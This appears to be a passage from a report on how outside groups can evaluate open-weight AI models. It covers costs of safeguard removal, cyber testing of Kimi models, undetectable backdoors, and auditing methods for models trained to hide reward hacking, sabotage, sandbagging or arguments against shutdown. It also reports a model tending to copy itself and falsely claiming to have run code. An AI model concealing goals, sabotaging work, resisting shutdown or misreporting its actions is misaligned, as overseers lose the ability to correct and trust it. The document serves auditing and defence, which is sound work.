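A human uplift trial measures how much a model improves people's performance. Researchers give one group access to the model and a control group only ordinary resources such as the internet, then compare the results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. About 5% of those with access to language models completed the core series of tasks, compared with about 7% of those who had only the internet. The group with language models did somewhat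 better on most of the individual tasks, but the differences could have been chance. The trial used mid-2025 models, and so few people finished that it could have missed a modest effect. It is still better evidence about novices than any quiz score, but it required a laboratory, trained supervisors and weeks of the participants' time.

In expert red-teaming, specialists act as attackers and probe the model for weaknesses. They can follow up on a half-correct answer, which a fixed quiz doesn't allow. The main drawback is how much of their time it takes, and few people have the right knowledge.

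Long agent tasks test whether a model can carry out an attack instead of just describing it. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 on UK AISI's "The Last Ones", a simulated company network where each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of one such attempt at about $85 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Ten attempts with GLM-5.2 would therefore cost about $460, which a volunteer group could raise. Building a realistic network of about 20 machines with a working 32-step attack hidden in it would be harder for the group, because that takes security experts.

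### Why a low score is only a lower bound

A success proves that a model can do a task, but a failure may only mean that the elicitation was poor. The best score that testers have found can therefore never be higher than the best score that somebody could get:

best score found so far ≤ best score possible

This holds only if the scoring is sound. A score will overstate what a model can do if the model guesses correctly on a multiple-choice quiz, has memorized the answers from its training data or misleads an AI judge.

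Refusals can make a model score far below its ability. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while experts scored about 20%. After OpenAI removed the refusals and trained the model further, it scored higher than the experts. Anyone who had tested only the released version could have wrongly concluded that it lacked the knowledge to answer.

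Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured this effect across models of very different sizes. The researchers work at FAR.AI, a non-profit safety organisation. They tested Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families, from half a billion to 405 billion parameters, before and after removing the safeguards. To their knowledge, nobody had a set of truly dangerous questions with expert answers, and publishing one would have been risky. They used a simple estimate instead:

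effective dangerous capability = share of WMDP questions answered correctly × share of harmful requests complied with

On the biology questions, accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of harmful requests about biological weapons, but models without safeguards complied with up to 95%. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy on the biology questions, so the safeguards had reduced compliance without removing the underlying knowledge.

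The "safety gap" is the difference between the estimates before and after safeguards are removed, and it grew with model size in both families. Much of this growth occurs because the gap is the rise in compliance multiplied by accuracy, and larger models are more accurate. If removing safeguards raises compliance from 5% to 95% in both a smaller and a larger model, the gap is 0.90 × 0.55 = 0.50 for the smaller model with 55% accuracy and 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.77 for the larger one with 85%. An auditor who tests only the released versions could miss this trend, because larger models are more accurate but also refuse reliably.

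The estimate is crude. A model with no relevant knowledge that complied with every request would still score about 0.25 by guessing among four options. Multiplying the two shares also assumes that a model is as good at answering dangerous questions as harmless ones, and Dombrowski and colleagues accept that this may overstate the danger. They tested only two model families, neither of which had safeguards designed to resist tampering. One way of removing safeguards also made answers to ordinary questions noticeably worse, which the WMDP scores did not show. The study provides convincing evidence that safeguards hide more dangerous capability in larger models, but not a reliable measure of how much more.

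### How the running budget changes the result

Reasoning models and agents can use more tokens to check their work, recover from mistakes and try another approach, so a tester who stops them early may record a failure where a longer run would have succeeded. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran six closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks, with token budgets well above the usual ones, and let the models submit more than one answer. They also used UK AISI's results from two cybersecurity tests.

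For tasks that a model either solves or fails, the calculation is simple:

score at budget *t* = attempts that succeeded within *t* tokens ÷ all attempts

The tester records how many tokens each successful attempt had used when it first got the right answer. One set of long runs then gives the score at every smaller token budget, so the tester doesn't have to repeat the test for each one. If a plot of score against budget is still rising at the largest budget, the final score understates what the model could do with more tokens.

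| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
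| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only twelve problems. More tokens don't help on every benchmark, since all six models levelled off within the usual token budget on HealthBench. On FrontierMath, newer models generally kept improving for longer.

Repeated attempts also helped more when the models got feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, they added 25 percentage points when the models learned whether each answer was right, and 9 when they did not. Testers can justify generous retries more easily in cybersecurity than in biology. Hackers get this feedback automatically, because an attack on a computer either works or fails, while a novice following a laboratory procedure may wait days to find out that something went wrong. McFadyen and colleagues also counted an attempt as successful if any of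 its answers was right, so the score overstates how much the model would help a user who can't tell which answer that is.

UK AISI's cybersecurity tests show that testing a model with a small token budget can underestimate its abilities. Working with the security company Irregular, the institute found that each doubling of the budget raised success rates by about the same amount, and that models solved about 8% of its tasks only when it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports an average cost of around $10 per run at the higher limit, and a maximum below $60. At that average, five attempts at each of the 96 tasks in the institute's full set would cost about $4,800.

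Longer tasks need larger token budgets. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, and millions for one that takes an hour. No model the institute tested completed "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens. At an 80% success rate, the strongest models could complete tasks that take a person roughly 2 hours when limited to 2.5 million tokens, and roughly 14 hours when limited to 50 million. Folkerts, Payne and colleagues' *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) reports that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens produced gains of up to 59% on simulated attacks, and required no extra technical skill from the person running the model.

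Readers often can't tell how large a token budget testers used. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources of benchmark results, including papers, developers' own documents and leaderboards, and 42 of them gave no token limit. A volunteer group can do better for free by publishing its limit and the full curve of results against budget. It can also work out the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. This usually falls at first as the budget grows, then rises as more tokens go to runs that fail anyway. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible place to start when money is short, although testing there doesn't show the most the model can do.

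### An outside team tests Kimi K2.5

Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in early 2026 without a safety evaluation, so outside researchers did one. In *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* (2026), Yong and colleagues tested the model's willingness and ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, and its skill at cyberattacks. They also looked for sabotage, political censorship, bias and compliance with other harmful requests. Some tests were simple questions, and others had the model work as an agent.

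Kimi K2.5 did about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on tests of knowledge that could be used for good or harm, but it refused far fewer weapons-related requests. It was competitive at cybersecurity tasks, though the team saw no sign that it could find and exploit software flaws on its own at the level of the best models. It showed a worrying ability to sabotage work and a tendency to copy itself, but no long-term malicious goals.

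The team also produced a version of the model without most of its safeguards. An experienced tester needed less than $500 of computing and about ten hours to cut refusals on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, from 100% to 5%. OpenAI's imagined attacker had at least two thousand times as much to spend, but on making gpt-oss more capable, which is much harder than removing refusals. A small team can therefore test what a model can already do without its safeguards, but not how much more capable a rich attacker could make it.

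Yong and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary. They inferred from the model's answers that it might help people who want to build weapons, but they did not run an uplift trial. The evaluation was still useful to users, because the developer had given them no information about the model's dangerous capabilities. It also covered far more than a typical government test of a single capability.

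### Two governments test Kimi K3

Three months later, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on cybersecurity alone, but in more depth. It completed an average of 17 steps on "The Last Ones", compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, which had been the open-weight model most capable of cyberattacks until then.

The institutes also used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. A model has to turn each flaw into a working attack, and it earns credit for intermediate stages. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker likes, with any of the 41 flaws. The strongest models achieved it with an average of 20 flaws. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in either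 test.

These results support the claim that Kimi K3 was well behind the best closed models, but they measure its absolute ability less precisely. Its one success in ten attempts at "The Last Ones" is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The human baseline is also uncertain, since the institutes estimate that an expert would need roughly 20 hours for the attack, whereas Folkerts and colleagues had estimated 14. Because of the way Kimi K3 was hosted, the institutes could run only some of their usual tests, so their overall estimate of its cyber capability is based on ExploitBench alone.

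The institutes had several advantages over volunteers. They could test the American closed models with their safeguards switched off, which made the comparison fairer than testing the public versions would have. They had private tests whose answers were unlikely to be in any model's training data, simulated networks built by experts, and results for earlier models under similar conditions. They could also afford to run every model for up to 100 million tokens per attempt. However, they had little time. They also did not report on a version of Kimi K3 with further training, so the assessment did not cover the worst case that OpenAI had looked for in gpt-oss.

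UK AISI reports a similar limit in its study of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It made no special effort to adapt its set-up to those models and says that it probably underestimated them slightly. Volunteers could help here because, once the weights are public, many people can try different prompts and tools on the same model. A single reproducible success would raise the lower bound on its measured capabilities.

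Official results also go out of date quickly. In October, Moonshot said that it had reduced the hacking ability of its new open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). In December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the model matched Anthropic's strong closed model from June on three new simulated networks with better defences than the old ones. Neither model completed the institute's hardest network. Moonshot may well have weakened the model, but outsiders can't compare it with a version that the company never released. They can measure the ability that remains, which in this case was considerable.

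### Which tests volunteers can run

The table assumes that volunteers use a small model at home or pay a hosting service for a large one.

| Test | Main needs | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|
| Public knowledge quiz | Up to about $60 for a large model | Volunteers |
| Refusals of harmful requests | Public questions, an AI judge and some human checking | Volunteers |
| Public hacking exercises | An isolated computer and often $10 or more per long run | Volunteers with some money |
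| Quiz on a model without safeguards | For larger models, eight rented H100s at about $31 an hour | Experienced volunteers with money and strict control of the modified copy |
| Long simulated cyberattack | $1 to $85 per run, plus an expert-built network | Volunteers with money, if someone lends them the network |
| Worst-case further training | At least $1 million and specialist training data | Developers, governments and a few large laboratories |
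| Detailed questions about weapons | Vetted specialists and secure storage for questions and answers | Government institutes and approved partners |
| Human uplift trial in biology | A laboratory, supervisors, participants and ethical approval | Universities and specialist organisations |

Volunteers are best placed to run cheap tests on many models. Government institutes concentrate on a few leading models, while developers constantly release new versions and other people publish modified copies. A distributed group could run the same public tests on each of them, in many languages, and flag any unexpected jump in scores for closer study. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists fixed model versions, repeatable test procedures and community review among the strengths of open-weight evaluation, and all three suit this work. Agarwal's audit of Kimi K3 showed that one person can test a lot alone.

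With more money, the same group could run longer agent tasks and raise its token limits, but it would still need experts to judge whether a model's answer about a pathogen is correct and whether it would help an attacker who already has a search engine. Volunteers without that training may mistake a confident paragraph from a textbook for a dangerous secret, or overlook a practical detail that matters. A good marking guide would help them, but for weapons questions the guide may be too dangerous to share. The sensible arrangement is for volunteers to screen models with harmless questions and for vetted specialists to follow up worrying results in private.

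## Searching for hidden behaviours

An auditor searching for a hidden behaviour may not know what the behaviour is or what triggers it. Researchers have tried four main methods: sending the model very large numbers of prompts, reading its activations, fine-tuning it to see what it learns unusually easily, and letting AI agents investigate it.

### Why prompting can miss a trigger

Suppose somebody trains a model to write insecure code whenever three particular tokens appear in a row in its instructions. If the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the number of possible triggers is

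100,000 × 100,000 × 100,000 = 10¹⁵

At Moonshot's prices, a 1,000-token answer from Kimi K3 costs 1.5 cents, so testing every candidate trigger separately would cost $15 trillion. An auditor could cut the cost to roughly $18 billion, including the longer input, by putting about a thousand candidates in each prompt. Adding one more token to the trigger would multiply the cost by 100,000.

A trigger can also be a situation instead of an exact string. Some of the models Kane and colleagues built misbehaved when their instructions implied, in any of several wordings, that nobody would check their answers. An experienced auditor might think to try that, but few would think to try a particular company's name or a date three years away.

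Cryptography can make a backdoor infeasible to find by guessing inputs. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed how to add a backdoor to any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) using digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message comes from the holder of a secret key. The altered model gives the same answers as the original unless the input contains a valid signature, which the holder of the key can add to any input by changing it slightly. Cryptographers believe that nobody without the key can, in practice, compute even one input on which the two models differ. Even an observer who has collected inputs that trigger the backdoor can't make a new one.

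Some behaviours escape notice simply because they are rare, and the remedy for those is to run the same prompts many times.

### Searching with very many prompts

Accidental behaviours are easier to find, because nobody designed their triggers to be hard to guess. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) searched six open-weight models for problems such as harmful advice, misinformation and false claims about what the model had done. One method used white-box access to evolve prompts towards a chosen behaviour, and the other generated prompts in bulk and tested them all.

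Researchers found more than 1,300 patterns of behaviour and published over 175,000 transcripts. DeepSeek-V4-Flash replied in Russian to an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat. When a user with crippling medical bills asked how to help their family, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B recommended suicide. Some behaviours appeared in about 1% of responses to a prompt, and others in nearly all of them.

An AI judge assessed the responses by answering a list of yes/no questions for each behaviour, and the automated search tended to exploit any gap in the list. With an early version of the list, the judge counted advice to put ice on the skin as encouraging self-harm. People reviewed transcripts over several rounds, and an AI agent revised the questions until the judge's verdicts consistently matched those of the human reviewers.

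The search covered only behaviours that a single message can bring out, and the researchers had to describe each behaviour before they could look for it. They would have missed a model that misbehaves late in a long conversation or in a way nobody thought to describe. Volunteers can still rerun the published prompts cheaply on new versions and modified copies of the same models.

### Reading activations

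White-box access lets an auditor examine a model's activations, which may differ between a lie and an honest answer even if both look equally plausible. A probe is a small classifier that learns such a difference from labelled examples. Goyal and colleagues used probes to measure how far an auditor can trade access to a model against data and computing power.

In one experiment, they tried to detect lies by four open-weight models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. In the training examples, a user asked whether a statement was true, and the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) told the model either to be truthful or to deceive. An answer counted as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave the wrong verdict on a statement that it otherwise judged correctly. The probe saw the question and the answer but not the system prompt.

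The researchers varied access, data and computing power. Access ranged from the answer's text, to the probabilities of its words, to the model's hidden layers. Data ranged from 100 to 3,000 transcripts, and computing power, measured by the number of parameters in the probe, ranged from 1,200 to 30,000. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

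| Access | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Access to the model's hidden layers made the biggest difference. Adding the layer nearest the output raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer raised it by 0.01 or less. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. How much one resource could make up for another also varied between models. From the text alone, probes scored 0.78 on Mistral's model and 0.91 on Google's Gemma, and on Mistral's model extra data could make up for the missing hidden layers.

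The task mattered even more. Data and computing power helped auditors more than access did when they estimated how differently a small classifier treats two groups of people. But auditors had to see more than the final prediction to catch a developer who passes off a model's response to one input as its response to another. With the prediction alone, they did no better than guessing, however much data or computing power they had.

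The lie-detection results favour open-weight audits because the most valuable resource, access to the model's internals, comes free with the download. The probe is tiny, and two H100s, which can hold a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, rent for about $8 an hour.

However, the probes worked well only on the kind of lie they were trained on. With full access and all the data, they averaged 0.99 on that kind and 0.67 on others, such as denying knowledge to a user who states a harmful purpose. On one of these other kinds, the probes for two of the models did no better than chance. Extra training data made results on the other kinds slightly worse on average, plausibly because it fitted the probes more closely to the kind they were trained on. An auditor looking for an unknown behaviour has no labelled examples of it, so 0.67 is the more realistic estimate of how well a probe would do.

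### Limited-parameter fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can expose a behaviour without its trigger. A model that already has the behaviour should need only a small push to show it everywhere, while a model without it has to learn it from scratch. Kane and colleagues make this difference measurable by limiting how much of the model can change. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Collect a few hundred examples of an assistant openly showing the suspected behaviour, with no trigger present.
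2. Fine-tune the model on them, usually for 100 steps, but update only a randomly chosen fraction *p* of the trainable parameters.
3. Every few steps, have an AI judge score how strongly the model shows the behaviour on prompts outside the training set.
4. Repeat with other fractions, including *p* = 1, which updates every trainable parameter.
5. Do the same with controls and compare the results.

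Some behaviours are harder to teach than others, so the researchers divide by the score from unrestricted training. They call the result recovered elicitability:

*R* = score when training a fraction *p* ÷ score when training everything

If the judge's score is 40 after training 5% of the parameters and 80 after training all of them, *R* is 0.5. A high *R* at a small *p* suggests that the behaviour was already in the model. The right *p* depends on the model, because training too few parameters changes nothing, while training too many lets almost any model learn almost anything.

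A control can be a model or a dataset. A control model is similar in size to the target but, as far as anyone knows, lacks the behaviour. A control dataset contains examples of a behaviour that nobody expects the target to have, so training the target on it shows how fast the target learns something new.

#### Tests on planted behaviours

The first tests used model organisms, models that researchers train to have a known flaw. Kane and colleagues made five from Qwen3-8B. Each had one flaw, such as endorsing faulty reasoning, ignoring an obvious danger or arguing against its own shutdown, and showed it only when the system prompt implied that nobody was reviewing the answers. Each had a control model that behaved well under the same prompts.

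Ten ordinary attacks failed to distinguish the model organisms from their controls. Half planted the opening words of a confession in the model's answer, and half asked the model to continue a third-person account of an assistant's bad habit. When the researchers fine-tuned only 5% of the parameters, every model organism showed its behaviour more strongly than its control did. For most behaviours, the gap was widest when they trained 3 to 10% of the parameters.

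They then dropped the control models and trained each of the five organisms on all five sets of examples. At 5%, four organisms recovered nearly all of their own behaviour but not the others'. The fifth organism's behaviour was laziness, which meant stopping partway through a list of tasks. None of the models learned it well, including the one that already had it.

For a harder test, Kane and colleagues used models built by others, from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). These models have hidden behaviours and extra training not to disclose them. They tried 13 of the versions based on Qwen3-14B and kept the seven that met criteria fixed in advance. Each model had to show its hidden behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than ordinary Qwen3-14B. Limited-parameter fine-tuning separated all seven from ordinary Qwen3-14B, most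 clearly when it updated 10 to 20% of the LoRA parameters.

The examples here were related to the hidden behaviour but not identical. For a model sceptical of specific AI laws, for instance, the examples dismissed AI companies' internal safety checks and urged rapid deployment. This is encouraging because a real auditor would rarely guess a behaviour exactly, but the researchers still knew the hidden behaviour when they chose a related topic. The filter also removed some of the subtlest cases, which auditors would most want help finding, including a model that slightly favoured Russia's geopolitical interests.

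#### Tests on Gemma and Qwen

The method also worked on behaviours that nobody had planted. Other researchers had found that Google's Gemma3-27b-it expresses apparent distress after several turns of conversation, while Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct do not. When Kane and colleagues trained all three on 450 distressed answers, Gemma needed only 15 to 25% of the LoRA parameters to express as much distress as it did after unrestricted training. With 25% of the parameters, the other two still expressed less distress than they did after unrestricted training.

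In a second comparison on Gemma alone, 5% was enough for distress, but Gemma needed at least 25% to learn two arbitrary habits, answering English questions in Greek and mentioning birds in almost every sentence.

For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Kane and colleagues used the prompt search by Chowdhury and colleagues as a check. That search had found prompts that made the model claim to have run code it had not run, but none that made it lash out angrily or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the parameters, *R* was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for the other two behaviours.

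The agreement is striking, but it may have another explanation. This test had no control model, and Qwen's developers had probably trained it to avoid abuse and drug advice. That training could make those two behaviours unusually hard to teach, so Qwen's slowness to learn them wouldn't prove that it already had a habit of fabricating code. The Gemma result is stronger because the researchers compared it with both other models and other behaviours.

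#### What it cost, and what is missing

The experiments took about 541 GPU-hours on rented machines, roughly 469 on H100s and 72 on H200s. Sarı found a median H100 price of $3.92 an hour in November, and at that rate the H100 time would cost about $1,840. An H200 probably costs between an H100 and the newer B200, so the total would be roughly $2,100 to $2,400, plus fees for the AI judges. The itemised hours have no separate entry for Qwen3.6, so the true figure may be a little higher.

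Checking one suspicion is much cheaper. A run on Gemma took about one GPU-hour. Testing seven fractions on Gemma and two control models would take 21 runs and cost about $82 before any repeats. A small group of volunteers could afford that and share the sets of examples so that others don't have to write their own.

The researchers have not compared their method with others in a realistic audit, and they do not know how often it raises false alarms or misses a real behaviour. For $2,100, an auditor could instead buy about 140,000 answers from Kimi K3, or far more from a small model, and nobody has shown which approach would find more hidden behaviours. The ten attacks that failed on the first model organisms are a weak comparison because none included a system prompt saying that nobody was reviewing the answers, which a good auditor might have tried.

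The method also requires the auditor to suspect a particular behaviour and write examples of it. A positive result does not reveal the trigger, so the auditor still can't say when users will encounter the behaviour. For now, limited-parameter fine-tuning is best used to decide which suspected behaviours justify a resource-intensive prompt search.

### An auditing game

In an auditing game, one team plants a flaw in a model and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is. Marks and colleagues (2025) ran a prominent one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue reward hacking, or earning high scores in training in ways its developers did not intend, and then trained it to conceal this aim. Three of the four teams found the hidden objective. All three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth team could only prompt the model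 through an API, the interface programs use to reach a hosted model.

This is good evidence that deeper access helps, but not that open weights are enough, because the winners also had the training data. Only one team lost, so differences in skill or luck could also explain part of the result.

A follow-up suggests that the training data matters. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, Anthropic had AI agents play the same game. A single agent won 13% of the time and often lost because it stuck to an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%. Tools that interpret the model's internals and a search engine that finds passages in the training data by meaning were key to winning. Anthropic had developed the agents on the same game, so their success rate may be lower elsewhere.

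Another of Anthropic's agents held hundreds of conversations at once and found seven of ten planted behaviours. It also produced many worrying transcripts that a person had to read, work that volunteers could share.

### Automated auditors on many models

A game with one model cannot show which tools work in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of training the model not to confess. Some models learned the behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and others from invented documents that described it.

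An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could write 25,000 tokens before naming ten possible behaviours, and it succeeded if any of the ten was right. Besides ordinary chat, it could use several tools:

- Prefilling writes the first words of the model's answer and lets it continue.
- User sampling makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own.
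- Text completion drops the chat format and has the model continue a piece of raw text.
- Petri, a public auditing program, supplies summaries of conversations in which another AI model probed the target.
- White-box tools read activations or change them while the model is answering.

In some tests, a helper model wrote many varied inputs for the first three tools and returned all the results together.

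| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of those three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Steering activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools worked without reading activations, but they needed control over the exact text that enters the model. Anyone running the weights has this control, while many commercial chat services restrict it. In one case, a model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary chat rarely revealed this. With user sampling, the model wrote messages from imaginary users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent used these to identify the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs.

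White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, the tools lowered the average success rate by almost four points. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, no tool of any kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

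Part of the problem was how the agent used its tools. In two thirds of the runs where text completion was available, the agent never used it. On a model that cheats on coding tests, one white-box tool pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. A more capable agent, or a patient volunteer, might make better use of the same evidence.

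These success rates also come from a task easier than a real audit. The agent knew that every model had a planted behaviour and needed only one of its ten guesses to be right. An auditor of a real release doesn't know whether there is anything to find. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included harmless models as well. A person working with an auditing agent caught all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. But the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal what they were doing, and five models are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

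*Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026) also found little benefit from seeing inside a model. Liu and Yang asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to find planted relationships in small networks that predict deaths among hospital patients. With a tool for running calculations, it succeeded in all 39 runs and raised no false alarm in 21 runs on networks with nothing planted. It did equally well whether the tool exposed the weights or only the predictions. However, these networks had at most 38,401 weights and about 20 inputs, so a program could explore their behaviour thoroughly. A language model has too many possible inputs for any program to do the same.

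White-box access seems to matter more for some kinds of concealment. In auditing games by Taylor and colleagues (2025), black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

### How the auditor's instructions change the result

In Petri, an auditor model invents a situation and plays everyone in it except the target model, the target responds, and a judge model scores the transcript. Yong and colleagues used Petri for part of their evaluation of Kimi K2.5. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, October 2026) reported that Petri's scores can depend heavily on what the auditor model reads beforehand.

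The researchers tested four pairs of auditor and target models on coding tasks, usually with 20 runs for each combination. They looked for three behaviours: reward hacking (here, using an unintended workaround on an impossible task), following harmful instructions, and supporting a bad code change under pressure from the user. A panel of three AI judges scored each run from 1 to 10.

Giving the auditor a real codebase for inspiration lowered the average reward-hacking score from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pair and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another. The other two pairs scored near the minimum with or without the codebase. Giving the auditor transcripts of the target's earlier attempts at a similar benchmark raised the score in all four pairs, including from 1.7 to 6.1 in one.

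The transcripts may not have been the main reason for the increase, because most of it remained when the auditor read only the abstract of the paper that introduced the benchmark. This suggests that a clearer account of the behaviour helped the auditor design a better test. The researchers found no consistent effect on the other two behaviours, and the transcripts had no effect when the researchers framed reward hacking differently.

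An earlier study from Anthropic's fellowship programme reached a different result. Using real system prompts, tools and codebases in reward-hacking audits raised their win rate in comparisons of realism from 4.6% to 32.8%, but didn't significantly change how often the target cheated. Slater and colleagues saw scores fall again in three of four pairs when they tried a different scenario and set of resources, so the disagreement is unresolved. Until it is resolved, an automated auditor's score is hard to interpret without access to everything the auditor read.

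### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Open weights offer some defence against the signature backdoor described earlier, because the proof that it is undetectable covers only auditors who send queries. Someone who examines the network might notice the part that checks signatures. But Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a stronger result, in which even an auditor who sees the whole network and its training data can't tell whether the network contains a backdoor.

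In that construction, the attacker uses the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm starts from. Without the key, telling the tampered numbers from untampered ones would require solving a problem called continuous learning with errors. The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve this problem, which cryptographers widely believe but have not proven.

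The proof is also limited to one training method, random Fourier features, which is far simpler than the methods used to train modern language models. A similar proof covers networks with a single hidden layer of random units. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) stresses that the white-box results cover only these methods, not deep learning in general.

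Later work is closer to real systems. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the guarantee to modern architectures, including transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and reports tests on image classifiers. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a backdoor that no test could detect, even with unlimited computing power. It also argues that one of the 2022 constructions is weak, because an attacker without the key could fool the model more effectively than the person who held it.

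Some results also favour defenders. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies attackers whose method must work for a randomly chosen trigger. When computing power is limited, defending against them can be easier than learning the model's task from scratch, but it becomes impossible once the possible models are complex enough for their workings to be disguised.

This means that no audit of the finished weights can rule out a backdoor planted by a sufficiently skilled developer, though it doesn't suggest that undetectable backdoors are common in released models. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss defences that don't depend on detection, such as having the developer prove that it trained the model honestly, but volunteers can't arrange such a proof after a release. Further fine-tuning might disrupt a backdoor, but the researchers showed that the signature-based kind can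 survive it. Adding random noise to the input can also help, provided the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's changes to the input are.

### Working without the training data

Volunteers lack the training data, one of the two resources that the winning teams had in the auditing game. They have to look instead for traces that the data left in the model.

One way to search for hidden behaviours is user sampling. In the AuditBench case, it produced imaginary Anthropic employees who came from the conversations that had taught the model its favouritism. Another way is to compare a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, an AI agent that Minder and colleagues (2025) used to make such comparisons identified the subject of the fine-tuning much more accurately than agents that could only send prompts. Volunteers can make the same comparison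 when a developer publishes both the base model and the finished one, or when somebody uploads a modified copy of a well-known model.

Both methods may work less well on real releases than on test models. Fine-tuning on a single behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's internal representations. A behaviour that developed over months of training on mixed data would probably leave fainter, more scattered traces.

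### Concealment in larger models

Ashok and colleagues showed that methods that work on small models can fail on large ones. When they prompted a model with more than 70 billion parameters to hide knowledge, their classifiers failed even after training on short stories from that same model, which made the task much easier than a real audit. Using a larger classifier did not help.

By contrast, classifiers usually identified trained concealment with more than 95% accuracy in the smaller models, even when they had not been trained on that model or hidden topic. In a separate test on Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, they detected it reliably at every size. The training had made the models' writing less fluent and more repetitive. Ten computer science students who read the stories were right about 70% of the time for trained concealment and 64% for prompted concealment, but they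 often disagreed with one another.

These results are less alarming for open-weight models than for hosted ones. Someone who runs the weights writes the whole prompt, so a developer can't add an instruction to hide something. Ashok and colleagues call for developers to release weights for this reason. The remaining danger is concealment in the weights. The experiments may understate it, because a careful developer could try to train a model to conceal its knowledge without making its writing worse.

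Volunteers can still draw only limited conclusions from models that fit on a home graphics card, because the findings may not hold for larger models. AuditBench's main results come from a single model family at 70 billion parameters. The largest model that Kane and colleagues tested had 35 billion parameters, an eightieth of Kimi K3's total. Their results do not show whether a hidden behaviour would still stand out from a newly learned one in a model as large as Kimi K3.

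## Catching rare behaviours by pooling many runs

Some hidden behaviours have no particular trigger and appear only once in many thousands of runs. Searching for them suits scattered hardware better than any other part of an audit, because each run can be done separately.

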